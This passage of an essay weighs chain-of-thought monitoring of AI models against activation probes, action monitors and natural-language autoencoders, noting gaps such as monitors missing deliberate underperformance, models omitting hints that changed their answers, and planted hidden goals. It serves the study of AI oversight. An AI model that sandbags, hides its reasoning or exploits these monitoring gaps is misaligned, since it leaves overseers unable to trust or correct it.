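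Developers could also spend more money to make reasoning readable. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can be easier to monitor than a larger one of similar ability, but it costs more to run. This is another legibility tax, in the form of extra computing power instead of lower accuracy.

The industry group Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that technical and commercial pressures could end people's ability to monitor models' reasoning by reading it. It also says that other considerations might outweigh its recommendations, for instance if rewarding good reasoning steps made models safer but their text less informative.

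### The case for relying on other tools

Some researchers doubt that the written reasoning is worth so much effort. They argue that the actual reasoning happens in the activations, and that the text is only notes the model makes along the way. Well before Astra, tests had found that models often fail to mention hints that change their answers, and keep writing after their answer is fixed. These researchers think readable text gives overseers false confidence, and that overseers should put their effort into tools that don't depend on what a model writes.

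Some oversight tools do not depend on written reasoning. Monitors can check what an agent does, whatever it was thinking, and researchers can train probes on activations or translate activations into sentences. Taylor, writing in a personal capacity about *Loss of Oversight*, considers current oversight fairly decent. Researchers who deliberately give a model a hidden goal can usually find it again, for example by examining the model's internals, provided the model is aware of the goal. Taylor adds that researchers may now be working "on easy-mode" compared with what is coming. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read activations, but says in Astra's system card that nothing can replace a model that is aligned in the first place.

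The premise is right, but its defenders draw too strong a conclusion from it. Notes can be incomplete and still be necessary. A student who multiplies two ten-digit numbers on paper does the thinking in their head, but they could not finish without the paper, and a teacher who reads it learns a lot. The argument about depth shows that the same is true of a model on a long enough problem. Most of the evidence of unfaithful reasoning comes from multiple-choice questions and similar tasks, which the model could have answered without the text.

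The alternatives also have gaps. An action monitor can't easily tell when a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, because a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as a mistake. Natural language autoencoders can detect a model's unspoken suspicions, but their descriptions can also be false. People catch many of these errors by comparing the description with the text the model was processing. They couldn't do this for a model that passed activations to itself for thousands of steps, because there would be no text at those steps.

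If reliable tools for reading activations arrive before models stop needing to write out their reasoning, overseers may lose little. The tools are not yet that reliable. Anthropic does not consider its own reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and Korbak, who was then investigating the causes of the decline at OpenAI, wrote around the time of Astra's release that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now".
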